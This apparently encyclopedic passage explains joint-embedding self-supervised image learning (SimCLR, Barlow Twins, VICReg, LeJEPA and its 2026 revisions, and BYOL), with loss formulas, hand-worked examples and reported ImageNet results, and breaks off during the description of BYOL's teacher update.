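# Joint-embedding self-supervised learning (VICReg, Barlow Twins, DINO) and how much each method memorises its training images

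## How an image encoder learns from two views of the same picture

Joint-embedding self-supervised methods train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each picture into a vector (a list of numbers) without using human labels. Training pushes the encoder to give similar vectors for different views of the same picture, which are made by randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The best-known methods, SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam, Barlow Twins, VICReg and DINO, date from 2020 and 2021.

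Such an encoder should learn general patterns, for instance that feathers and beaks occur together, but it can also memorise details of individual training images. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, showed that a crop containing only the background of a training image can be enough to identify the object in the foreground, and sometimes to reconstruct it. Researchers have since compared how strongly the different methods memorise, with conflicting results.

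Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a task whose answers can be derived from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) lists early examples, such as predicting a photograph's colours from its greyscale version or the direction in which a program had rotated it. These tasks are useful because the network learns features that carry over to other work. These features matter most in fields like medicine, where labels are expensive. Matching two views of a picture is another task of this kind.

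### From one photograph to two vectors

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), is the easiest of the methods to follow. Given a photograph of a black swan on a lake, the training program cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels. Half the time it mirrors the result. With a probability of 80% it shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with a probability of 20% it removes colour, and half the time it adds blur. Running this procedure twice on the same photograph gives two views.

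Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms, so without the colour changes a network could match them by colour and learn little about what they show. When Chen and colleagues raised the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the features rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

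Both views then pass through the same backbone, the part of the network that users keep after training. In the standard SimCLR set-up, this is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and its output *h* has 2,048 numbers. A projector, a small network with one hidden layer, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z* of 128 numbers. The training loss compares the two *z* vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the backbone and projector together to bring the two vectors closer. Chen and colleagues' main experiments repeat this for 100 to 1,000 passes (epochs) over the whole image collection.

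### Why cropping links a background to its object

Crops can be as small as 8% of the picture, so one view of the swan photograph may show the bird's neck while the other shows only water. Training still pushes the network to give the two views similar vectors, even though the water's pixels do not reveal the bird. The network can do this by learning that water often accompanies waterbirds, or by storing the fact that this patch of water belongs with this swan. Tests of memorisation rely on this training to align parts of the same image, but it is difficult for them to distinguish the stored fact from the general regularity.

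Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) argued in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that training a network to match two crops of the same picture ought to do harm. Two crops of a living room may show a chair and a table, and training then pushes the network to treat chairs and tables alike. They proposed that the methods succeed anyway largely because most researchers train on ImageNet, whose photographs tend to centre on one object, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing. Matching parts also teaches the network to cope with partly hidden objects. They measured how steadily each network's most consistent units responded as conditions changed, on a 100-point scale. For hidden parts, MoCo v2, a relative of SimCLR, scored 84.2 and a ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 80.9. For changes of viewpoint, MoCo v2 scored 85.2 and the ResNet-50 scored 89.5.

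Other researchers have tried to weaken the link between object and background directly. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) describes the entangling of an object with its adjacent background as a bias, and proposes views that share an object but have different backgrounds. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) found less of a problem with cropping. MoCo also worked well on cluttered scenes, and more aggressive crops reduced accuracy on other tasks only slightly. These results concern how useful the features are, and an encoder can transfer well to new tasks while still associating a particular lake with a particular swan.

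### Collapse, and SimCLR's remedy

A network can minimise a loss that only pulls views together by giving the same vector for every picture, since any two views then match exactly. This failure is called complete collapse, and it leaves the vectors with no information about the pictures. In a milder failure, dimensional collapse, the vectors differ from picture to picture but span only some of the available dimensions.

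Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, detect the milder failure with the covariance matrix of the outputs,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{T},$$

where *N* is the number of images and $\bar z$ the average output. Each singular value of *C* measures how much the outputs vary along one direction. A few values at zero mean dimensional collapse; under complete collapse they are all zero.

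SimCLR prevents complete collapse by also pushing different pictures apart, which makes it a contrastive method. Balestriero and colleagues trace losses of this type back to 1993. In SimCLR, a batch of *N* photographs gives 2*N* views. For a view *i* whose partner from the same photograph is *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

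where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction works like the probability of picking the true partner out of all the other views in the batch. One of those views is the partner, and the remaining 2(*N* − 1), which come from other photographs, are the negatives. For a collapsed network all the similarities are equal, the fraction is 1/(2*N* − 1), and the loss stays at log(2*N* − 1), or about 9 for a batch of 4,096 photographs. Any network that tells the photographs apart does better than that, so the constant output is no longer a solution.

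The temperature sets how much the most similar negatives dominate. A negative whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight in the push at τ = 0.1, but only 1.1 times at τ = 1. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy was highest at τ = 0.1, where it reached 64.4%, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

SimCLR needs large batches because its negatives come only from the current batch. A few hundred random photographs may include no other waterbird, and crude cues are then enough to find the swan's partner. A batch of 8,192 gives every pair 16,382 negatives. After 100 epochs, Chen and colleagues measured 64.8% accuracy with that batch size and 57.5% with a batch of 256. Much of this gap came from the learning rate, because the small batch reached 62.8% under a different rule for adjusting the rate to the batch size. A difference of two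 to three points remained under that rule even after 800 epochs, so the extra negatives probably help, though less than the first comparison suggests. Large batches also need more hardware, and Chen and colleagues used between 32 and 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, depending on the batch size.

Negatives do not remove dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, computed *C* on the validation images, and found that a number of its 128 singular values had dropped to zero. They explain this with simplified linear networks. For a single layer with weights *W*, training follows

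$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1,$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ describes how much different images vary and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how much views of one image vary. If the views vary more than the images do along some direction, *X* is negative there and the weights shrink towards zero. Strong augmentation can therefore erase a dimension. With two or more layers the same thing can happen under mild augmentation, because each singular value of the weights grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the small ones fall far behind. The proofs cover linear networks only, but the zeros in the SimCLR measurement come from a real one.

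Later methods avoid collapse without negatives. Barlow Twins and VICReg use a loss based on statistics of the batch, while BYOL, SimSiam and DINO train the network to match the output of a second copy of itself.

### Judging the features and discarding the projector

Since training uses no labels, the loss is a poor guide to how useful the features are. Researchers usually test the features on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In a linear probe, they freeze the backbone, run labelled images through it, and train a single linear layer to predict the class from *h*. The layer's accuracy on unseen images measures how well the frozen features separate the classes. SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% after 1,000 epochs, compared with 76.3% for the same network trained on labels. With a network four times as wide, the gap was smaller, at 76.5% for SimCLR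 and 78.3% for training on labels.

Nearest-neighbour classification finds the labelled images whose vectors are closest to that of a new image and takes their most common label. It requires no further training, so it is a convenient way to test what information a vector already contains. Meehan and colleagues use it to guess the object in an image from a crop of the background.

Both evaluations normally use the backbone's output *h* and leave out the projector. Features from *h* are much better than features from the projector's output *z*, even though the loss acts on *z*. Chen and colleagues found *h* more than ten percentage points better under a linear probe, and *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing the projector can gain more than 30 points on ImageNet.

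Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector throws away whatever differs between views, including colour and orientation, which a later task may need. To check, they trained small classifiers to tell what had happened to an image before it entered the network:

| Question | Guessing | From the backbone (*h*) | From the projector (*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four rotations? | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
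| Original or with added noise? | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Colour or greyscale? | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The projector's output, *z*, retained almost no information about rotation, while the backbone's output, *h*, retained much of it. The projector also protects the backbone during training: when Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without one, the backbone's output showed dimensional collapse, which did not occur with a projector. The choice of layer also matters for memorisation, because Meehan and colleagues measure it at the projector unless they state otherwise, and most users never see that layer.

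Some memorisation studies compare joint-embedding methods with masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn from a single view of each image by hiding patches and reconstructing the missing pixels. MAE's frozen features separate classes less well than DINO's. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) lists ImageNet linear-probe accuracies of 68.0% for MAE and 78.2% for DINO, both with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

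### Where these encoders are in use

The most prominent joint-embedding encoder of 2026 is Meta's DINOv3, a descendant of DINO. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters and then compressed it into smaller ones for everyday use. They designed it to work with its weights frozen, so that one backbone can serve many tasks, including object detection, segmentation and depth estimation. They also point to fields such as histopathology, remote sensing and astronomy, which produce far more images than anyone can label.

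Meta (2026) describes one such use in a project of five US national laboratories. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv3 together with SAM 3, a model that outlines objects, on X-ray images from the laboratories' own instruments. In a study of drought in grapevines, the two models trace the water-carrying vessels in a scanned stem in about 15 minutes, which used to take experts a month for each time step. *AutoRASOR* (2026) uses one of the small DINOv3 models to compare regions of a sample while a scanning electron microscope runs autonomously. In *Back to the Feature* (2026), DINOv3 is the only learned component of a system that estimates the position and orientation of objects. The original DINOv3 learned from 1.689 billion images. Meta collected them from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound.

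## Barlow Twins and VICReg, which prevent collapse through batch statistics

Collapse can be detected from simple statistics of a batch. If a network gives the same vector for every picture, each number in that vector has zero variance across the batch. If the vectors span only a few dimensions, many of their numbers are correlated. Barlow Twins and VICReg, both from 2021 and co-written by Yann LeCun of Facebook AI Research, include these statistics directly in the loss.

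### The Barlow Twins loss

*Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) takes its principle from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode redundant input into statistically independent components. For an image encoder, this means each number in the output vector should carry information that the others lack.

Training starts with a batch of *N* pictures and two views of each. The network turns one set of views into a table $Z^A$ and the other into a table $Z^B$, each with a row for every picture and a column for every output number. After subtracting each column's mean, the program computes the cross-correlation between column *i* of one table and column *j* of the other:

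$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\,z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}},$$

where *b* runs over the pictures. Every entry lies between −1 and 1. The loss pushes this matrix towards the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$L_{BT}=\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2.$$

The diagonal term compares each output dimension across the two sets of views. Dividing by the square roots gives every column length 1, so the squared distance between the two columns for dimension $i$ is $2(1-C_{ii})$. Raising the correlation to 1 therefore makes the two views agree. It also rules out complete collapse, because a constant column cannot correlate with anything.

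The off-diagonal term compares different output numbers and is zero when they are uncorrelated. Zbontar and colleagues give it a weight λ of 0.005. With 8,192 output numbers, the matrix has 8,192 diagonal entries and about 67 million off-diagonal ones, so the off-diagonal entries can affect the loss even with a small weight.

The Barlow Twins paper tested the two terms of the loss separately in 300-epoch runs. With a linear probe on ImageNet, the full loss reached 71.4% accuracy and the diagonal term alone reached 57.3%. Because the off-diagonal term doesn't reward agreement between views, it reached only 0.1% on its own, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

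### The VICReg loss

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, use three terms: variance, invariance and covariance. The invariance term is the average squared distance between the two vectors of each picture,

$$s(Z,Z')=\frac1n\sum_i \lVert z_i-z'_i\rVert_2^2,$$

where *n* is the batch size. The variance term looks at one output number at a time, across the whole batch:

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right).$$

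Here *d* is the number of output numbers, $z^j$ collects the values of number *j* over the batch, and ε is 0.0001. A function of this shape is called a hinge. It costs nothing once the standard deviation reaches 1, and below that the cost grows in a straight line. The covariance term adds up the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix *C*(*Z*), this time with *n* − 1 in the denominator:

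$$c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}[C(Z)]_{i,j}^2.$$

The full loss applies the variance and covariance terms to each set of views on its own:

$$\ell = 25\,s(Z,Z')+25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+1\,[c(Z)+c(Z')].$$

The pseudocode in the VICReg paper computes the invariance term with a standard mean-squared-error function. In PyTorch, which the paper used, that function also divides by *d*, the number of outputs, by default. The printed formula and the code therefore differ by a factor of *d*, which is 8,192. Meehan and colleagues later found that the weight on the invariance term also affects how much VICReg memorises.

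The hinge uses the standard deviation instead of the variance so that the push to spread the outputs stays strong as they draw together. The slope of the variance with respect to one output $x_i$ is $2(x_i-\bar x)/(n-1)$, which shrinks as collapse approaches. The slope of the standard deviation σ is $(x_i-\bar x)/((n-1)\sigma)$. Its numerator and denominator shrink together, so the slope keeps its size until σ falls to about 0.01, where ε stops the denominator from shrinking further.

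Bardes and colleagues dropped terms from VICReg's loss and changed their weights, training for 100 epochs each time. Every run without the variance term collapsed, because a constant output has perfect agreement and zero covariance. Invariance and variance together gave 57.5% accuracy, and all three terms gave 68.6%. The weights mattered little as long as invariance and variance were weighted equally and well above covariance. Weights of 5, 5 and 1 gave 68.1%, and 50, 50 and 1 gave 68.3%. With all three weights at 1, the network collapsed. The covariance penalty falls with the fourth power of the outputs' scale, so shrinking the outputs easily reduces it, and the variance term probably needs a large weight to prevent that.

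VICReg without its covariance term (57.5%) scores almost the same as Barlow Twins without its off-diagonal term (57.3%). The runs differed in length, so the match is partly luck, but the algebra also suggests that the two reduced losses are similar. Because Barlow Twins standardises the columns, its diagonal term serves the same purpose as VICReg's separate invariance and variance terms.

### Four pictures worked by hand

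A batch of four pictures with two output numbers each is enough to show how every term works. Suppose both views of each picture give the same vector, so the two tables are identical and the invariance term is zero.

In the first batch the vectors are (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). Each output number has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3. Its standard deviation is about 1.15, above the threshold of 1, so the variance term is zero. The two numbers are always equal, so the second adds no information, and only the covariance term penalises this redundancy. The covariance between them is also 4/3, and it fills both off-diagonal entries of the matrix, so the covariance term is ½ × 2 × (4/3)² = 16/9.

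If the four vectors are instead at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the variances are unchanged. The products of the two numbers in each vector are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero, so the covariance penalty is also zero.

For Barlow Twins, the first batch gives a cross-correlation matrix full of ones. The diagonal term is 0, and the off-diagonal sum is 1² + 1² = 2, which λ reduces to 0.01. The square gives the identity matrix and a loss of exactly 0. The table adds two further batches, the same square at a tenth of its size and a fully collapsed batch:

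| Batch | VICReg variance | VICReg covariance | Barlow Twins diagonal | Barlow Twins off-diagonal (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of equal vectors | 0 | 16/9 | 0 | 2 |
| Corners of a square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The square at a tenth of its size | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vector (1, 1) four times | 0.99 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The small square has zero loss under Barlow Twins, because correlations do not depend on scale. Bardes and colleagues point out that the outputs can therefore shrink until they are constant to the computer's precision. The correlation for the collapsed batch is 0/0. Programmers avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes every correlation zero and the diagonal term 2.

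The remaining terms measure disagreement between views. If one set of views keeps the square and the other has the vectors of the third and fourth pictures swapped, the second number in each swapped vector has the wrong sign. VICReg's invariance term becomes (0 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2. In Barlow Twins, $C_{11}$ stays at 1 while $C_{22}$ falls to 0, so the diagonal term is 1.

### The recipes and results of 2021

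Barlow Twins and VICReg used nearly the same training setup. Both trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs in batches of 2,048 images, using LARS, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each layer and is common with large batches. The learning rate rose for 10 epochs and then fell along a cosine curve. Both methods created views with SimCLR's procedure and also solarised some of them, which inverts bright pixels. Training Barlow Twins took about 124 hours on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs.

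Barlow Twins and VICReg both reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet under a linear probe, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, 71.3% for SimSiam and 74.3% for BYOL. After fine-tuning on 1% of the ImageNet labels, Barlow Twins reached 55.0% and VICReg 54.8%, compared with 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone. Larger networks have since scored higher, but memorisation studies still use encoders from this period.

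Both projectors have three layers of 8,192 units. They widen the backbone's output, whereas SimCLR's projector narrows it, and Bardes and colleagues call theirs an expander. Their reason for the width is that two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as a variable distributed symmetrically around zero and its square do. A wide non-linear projector can compute many non-linear functions of the backbone's output, so decorrelating them removes more of the dependence than decorrelating the output directly. In their 100-epoch runs, accuracy rose from 55.9% with layers of 256 units to 68.6% with 8,192, and barely changed with wider layers.

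Neither method needs SimCLR's large batches. VICReg lost 0.7 points when the batch shrank from 2,048 to 256. At 256, Barlow Twins lost almost nothing, while SimCLR lost about four points. Zbontar and colleagues explain the difference between Barlow Twins and SimCLR through entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are. SimCLR in effect estimates entropy from distances between individual pictures, which takes many samples, whereas Barlow Twins in effect treats the outputs as Gaussian, so it needs only their covariances.

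### Branches that need not match

With a shared network, the two losses gave the same ImageNet accuracy. Zbontar and colleagues also tried decorrelating the outputs of a single set of views, which is closer to VICReg, and got similar early results.

The difference appears when the two views go through different networks, or branches. Barlow Twins correlates the output of one branch with that of the other, which works best when both have similar statistics. VICReg regularises each branch separately, and only the invariance term connects them. The branches can therefore have different weights, different architectures or even different kinds of input. Bardes and colleagues compared the options after 100 epochs:

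| Branches | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, shared weights | 64.4% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate weights | 63.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 63.9% | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small transformer | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.2% |

When the two networks had separate weights, Barlow Twins lost 4.5 points and VICReg lost 2.1. SimCLR lost only 1.3, though its score was lower to begin with. BYOL has no entry because its second network is a running average of the first, so the two must have the same architecture.

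Bardes and colleagues also matched photographs with captions, setting a different regularisation strength for each branch, which Barlow Twins does not allow. Given a photograph, VICReg ranked a correct caption first 33.6% of the time, compared with 31.4% for Barlow Twins. On a small collection of environmental sounds, one branch received the raw waveform and the other its spectrogram. A linear classifier trained on the learned representations reached 78.4% accuracy with VICReg and 75.4% with Barlow Twins. The best systems of the time scored about 95% on the same collection, but they used larger training sets and heavier augmentation, so the experiment shows only that training with mismatched branches can work.

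The variance term is also useful in other methods. SimSiam, for example, collapses without its predictor. Adding the variance term to this version raised its accuracy to 56.8%, and adding the covariance term as well raised it to 66.1%.

### How close this comes to contrastive learning

SimCLR pushes pictures apart, while Barlow Twins and VICReg decorrelate output numbers. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, showed that these two goals are closely related. Put the outputs of a batch in a matrix *K* with *M* rows, one for each output number, and *N* columns, one for each picture. They define two penalties:

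$$L_c=\lVert K^TK-\mathrm{diag}(K^TK)\rVert_F^2,\qquad L_{nc}=\lVert KK^T-\mathrm{diag}(KK^T)\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ means the sum of all squared entries. The entries of $K^TK$ are dot products between pictures, so $L_c$ is a contrastive penalty. The entries of $KK^T$ are dot products between output numbers, so on centred outputs $L_{nc}$ is VICReg's covariance penalty up to a constant factor.

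Before removing the diagonals, the two sums of squares are always equal. The diagonal entries are squared lengths of columns and rows, and moving them to the other side gives an exact identity:

$$L_{nc}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert K_{j,\cdot}\rVert_2^4=L_c+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert K_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2^4.$$

In the four-picture batches, $L_{nc}$ is 32 and $L_c$ is 48 for the two pairs of equal vectors, and they are 0 and 16 for the corners of the square. Going from the pairs to the square lowers both by 32, so decorrelating the two numbers also separates pictures that shared a vector. The contrastive penalty $L_c$ cannot fall to zero here because four vectors in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

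The two penalties move together exactly in this example because every row has length 2 and every column has length √2 in both batches. Garrido and colleagues assume equal lengths in both directions to prove full equivalence, but real methods fix the lengths in only one. SimCLR fixes the length of each picture's vector, while Barlow Twins fixes the length of each output number's values across the batch, and VICReg does the latter approximately. Without the assumption, Garrido and colleagues can prove only wide bounds. For 2,048 pictures with vectors of length 1 and 8,192 output numbers, the sum over rows could lie between 512 and about 4.2 million. The upper end corresponds to collapsed outputs, though, and in practice they found sums less than 10 times the lower end.

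SimCLR fits the scheme only loosely, because its loss keeps falling as the similarity between two pictures drops below zero, while $L_c$ is lowest when their vectors are at right angles. Garrido and colleagues prove that with unlimited negatives, SimCLR's similarities still average zero, with variance 1/*M*. Replacing each similarity with its absolute value changed the accuracy only from 68.6% to 68.7%.

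They then turned VICReg into SimCLR step by step, training for 100 epochs at each step. VICReg scored 68.1% unchanged, 68.0% when its covariance term was given an exponential form like SimCLR's, and 67.9% when that term was also applied to images instead of output dimensions. SimCLR with its original settings scored 66.3%, although the theory gave no reason to expect a gap. With VICReg's projector, a temperature of 0.15 and a new learning rate, it reached 68.6%. They also found that popular SimCLR code for training on several chips scaled the gradients wrongly, and that correcting this mattered a good deal. After 1,000 epochs, a version of SimCLR scored 72.6% and VICReg 73.3%. They attribute this remaining gap to the compute needed to tune such long runs.

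Experiments by Garrido and colleagues also suggest that VICReg depends less on very wide outputs than was believed. Bardes and colleagues had varied the size of the hidden layers and the output together. With an output of 256 numbers, Garrido and colleagues raised accuracy from the original 55.9% to 61.4% through tuning and to 65.0% with larger hidden layers. Accuracy peaked at 1,024 output numbers.

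The identity implies that leaving out negatives does not by itself prevent a method from distinguishing individual training images. It does not imply that the methods memorise equally, because it concerns only the penalties, and the experiments measured accuracy rather than memorisation.

### LeJEPA and the shape of the whole distribution

VICReg controls the variances and covariances of the outputs, but many different distributions share the same values. The square batch, for example, satisfies every VICReg term even though each of its output numbers takes only two values. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) concluded that the outputs should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction.

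The arguments for evenly spread features assume that nobody knows in advance what the features will be used for. If a linear probe is fitted by least squares, the total variance of its weights is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, where the $\lambda_k$ measure how much the features vary along each main direction. With two directions and a total spread of 2, this sum is 2 for an even split and about 2.67 for a split of 1.5 and 0.5. An even spread therefore makes the probe least sensitive to the particular labelled examples. When the probe also penalises large weights, there is always some task on which uneven features give a more biased result. These arguments require equal spread but not a Gaussian. A further theorem, about nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors, shows that only the Gaussian minimises the leading part of the error for a given total variance.

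LeJEPA replaces VICReg's variance and covariance terms with a single one called SIGReg. Testing the shape of a cloud in thousands of dimensions directly is impractical, but its projections onto all possible lines determine it completely. SIGReg draws a random set of directions at each training step, 1,024 in the recommended setting, and projects the batch onto each of them. For a direction *a*, it computes the characteristic function of the projected values, an average of waves that identifies a distribution uniquely, and compares it with that of a standard Gaussian:

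$$N\int\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,it\,a^Tz_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt.$$

The weight *w*(*t*) keeps the integral finite, which the program approximates with 17 points between −5 and 5. Projecting the square batch onto its first axis gives the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, whose characteristic function is cos *t*. At *t* = 3 this is −0.99, while the Gaussian's is 0.01, so SIGReg penalises a batch that VICReg accepts.

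The loss keeps the invariance term in a slightly different form, which pulls the vectors of all views of a picture, usually eight, towards the average of its large crops. The total loss is (1 − λ) times this term plus λ times SIGReg, with a suggested λ of 0.05, so one weight replaces VICReg's three. Balestriero and LeCun also recover VICReg as a special case by testing only whether each projection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They advise against that version because matching a few moments still allows degenerate solutions. VICReg's covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of outputs, whereas SIGReg's computation per direction grows linearly with that number.

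LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy under a linear probe on ImageNet, compared with 73.2% for VICReg. But LeJEPA used a ViT-H/14, which is far larger than VICReg's ResNet-50, so the gap is weak evidence that its loss is better. LeJEPA's training loss also tracks the quality of the features. The rank correlation between the loss and accuracy was about 0.85, and nearly 0.99 after a correction for λ. Researchers can therefore choose between training runs without labels, which is hard to do with most joint-embedding losses.

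### Revisions in 2026

In *VISReg*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) found that SIGReg's gradient vanishes when the outputs collapse. For example, if every projected value equals the same small number *u*, the squared gap at frequency *t* has slope $2te^{-t^2/2}\sin(tu)$ in *u*, which goes to zero as *u* does. Bardes and colleagues had avoided the same problem by using the standard deviation instead of the variance.

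VISReg therefore brings back a variance term, $(1-\sigma_j)^2$ averaged over the output numbers. Unlike the hinge in VICReg, it also penalises standard deviations above 1. A shape term replaces the covariance term. To compute it, the program divides each output number by its standard deviation, projects the batch onto random directions, sorts the projected values and compares them with the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. Along the first axis of the square batch, the sorted values are −1, −1, 1 and 1 and the targets are about −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84, which gives a mean squared gap of 0.29. A small extra term keeps the average output at zero.

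With the same backbone, DINO scored more than three points higher than VISReg on ImageNet with a linear probe. After fine-tuning, VISReg did better, both on ImageNet and on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Other work from 2026 changes the target or how to reach it. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) builds on the VICReg loss and also pushes the lengths of the vectors to follow the chi distribution, as the lengths of standard Gaussian vectors do. Kuang and colleagues aim for sparse outputs, in which many numbers are zero. Giakoumoglou and colleagues place this work in the line from VICReg to LeJEPA. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) fits one Gaussian to the vectors of both views together, and a term in its likelihood controls the covariance. Huang warns that if the likelihood uses the batch's own covariance, the term that pulls the two views together can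 become constant and no longer train the network.

In November, Das and Chaudhari (2026) challenged LeJEPA directly in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They built batches of 256 vectors with 64 numbers each, confined the vectors to 48 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. All of these batches passed the test for Gaussianity, and their SIGReg penalties were lower than those of real Gaussian samples. When the vectors used only 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches still passed.

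Adding more random directions did not help, because the effect of collapse is hard to distinguish from chance variation in a small batch. For vectors confined to *r* of *d* dimensions, the spread varies between random directions by $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, or about 0.010 for 48 of 64. Chance alone produces a variation of about 2/*N* in a batch of *N*, which is 0.008 for 256 vectors. With 1,024 vectors, the chance variation falls to 0.002, and the test rejects the collapsed batches. LeJEPA's trained features were also far from isotropic throughout training, so the weakness is not confined to artificial batches.

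Das and Chaudhari also dispute LeJEPA's target, an isotropic Gaussian. They say LeJEPA's argument covers the worst case over all possible tasks, while natural tasks have structure that uneven features can exploit. The invariance term also works against this target, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. If a picture's views all have length ρ and their directions disagree by an amount *D*, the picture contributes to the term in proportion to ρ²*D*. Suppose two pictures have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have vectors of length 1 and the other vectors of length 2. Their contributions sum to 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 if the more consistent picture gets the longer vectors, and to 1.7 if it gets the shorter ones. Training thus gives ambiguous pictures shorter vectors, and length comes to depend on direction.

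PolarReg, a replacement for SIGReg, has one term for the lengths and another for the directions, and lets the two depend on each other. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg scored 78.9% and PolarReg scored 81.0%. Adding a third term to force the lengths and directions to be independent lowered PolarReg's score to 80.0%, which supports the claim that independence is the wrong goal. On the full ImageNet, PolarReg matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and ended 1.8 points higher.

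PolarReg's direction term, like contrastive losses, uses dot products between embeddings of different pictures. It compares their distribution with the one random directions would produce, which has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, the same values that Garrido and colleagues derived for SimCLR. Large image collections often contain duplicates, and the direction term is far more sensitive to them than SIGReg is. One repeated picture in a batch of 256 multiplies the direction term by 6.2 but raises SIGReg by 0.8%.

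## BYOL, SimSiam and DINO, which learn from a second copy of the network

Unlike Barlow Twins and VICReg, whose losses penalise collapse directly, BYOL and SimSiam have losses that only reward agreement between two views. They avoid collapse through the way their weights are updated. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, which is a copy or an average of the student, and no gradient flows through the teacher. DINO uses the same arrangement and adds two simple operations on the teacher's output.

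### BYOL's student and teacher

BYOL grew out of an experiment that Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) describe in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. They took a network with random weights, whose features gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet under a linear probe, and trained a second network to predict its outputs from a different view of the same picture. The second network's features reached 18.8%. The target could not collapse because it never changed. Using the second network as the next target might improve the features again, and BYOL turns this into a continuous process.

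BYOL's student has a backbone, a projector and an additional small network, the predictor. The teacher has the same kind of backbone and projector but no predictor. The student receives one view of a picture and outputs a prediction *q*, while the teacher receives the other view and outputs *z*′. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1:

$$L=\left\lVert \frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}-\frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right\rVert_2^2=2-2\,\frac{q\cdot z'}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}.$$

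The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The program then swaps the views, computes the loss again, and adds the two results.

When the program computes the gradient, it treats *z*′ as a constant, which programmers call a stopped gradient. Only the student's weights θ follow the gradient. The teacher's weights ξ move slightly towards the student's after every step,

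$$\xi\leftarrow\mu\,\xi+(1-\mu)\,\theta,$$

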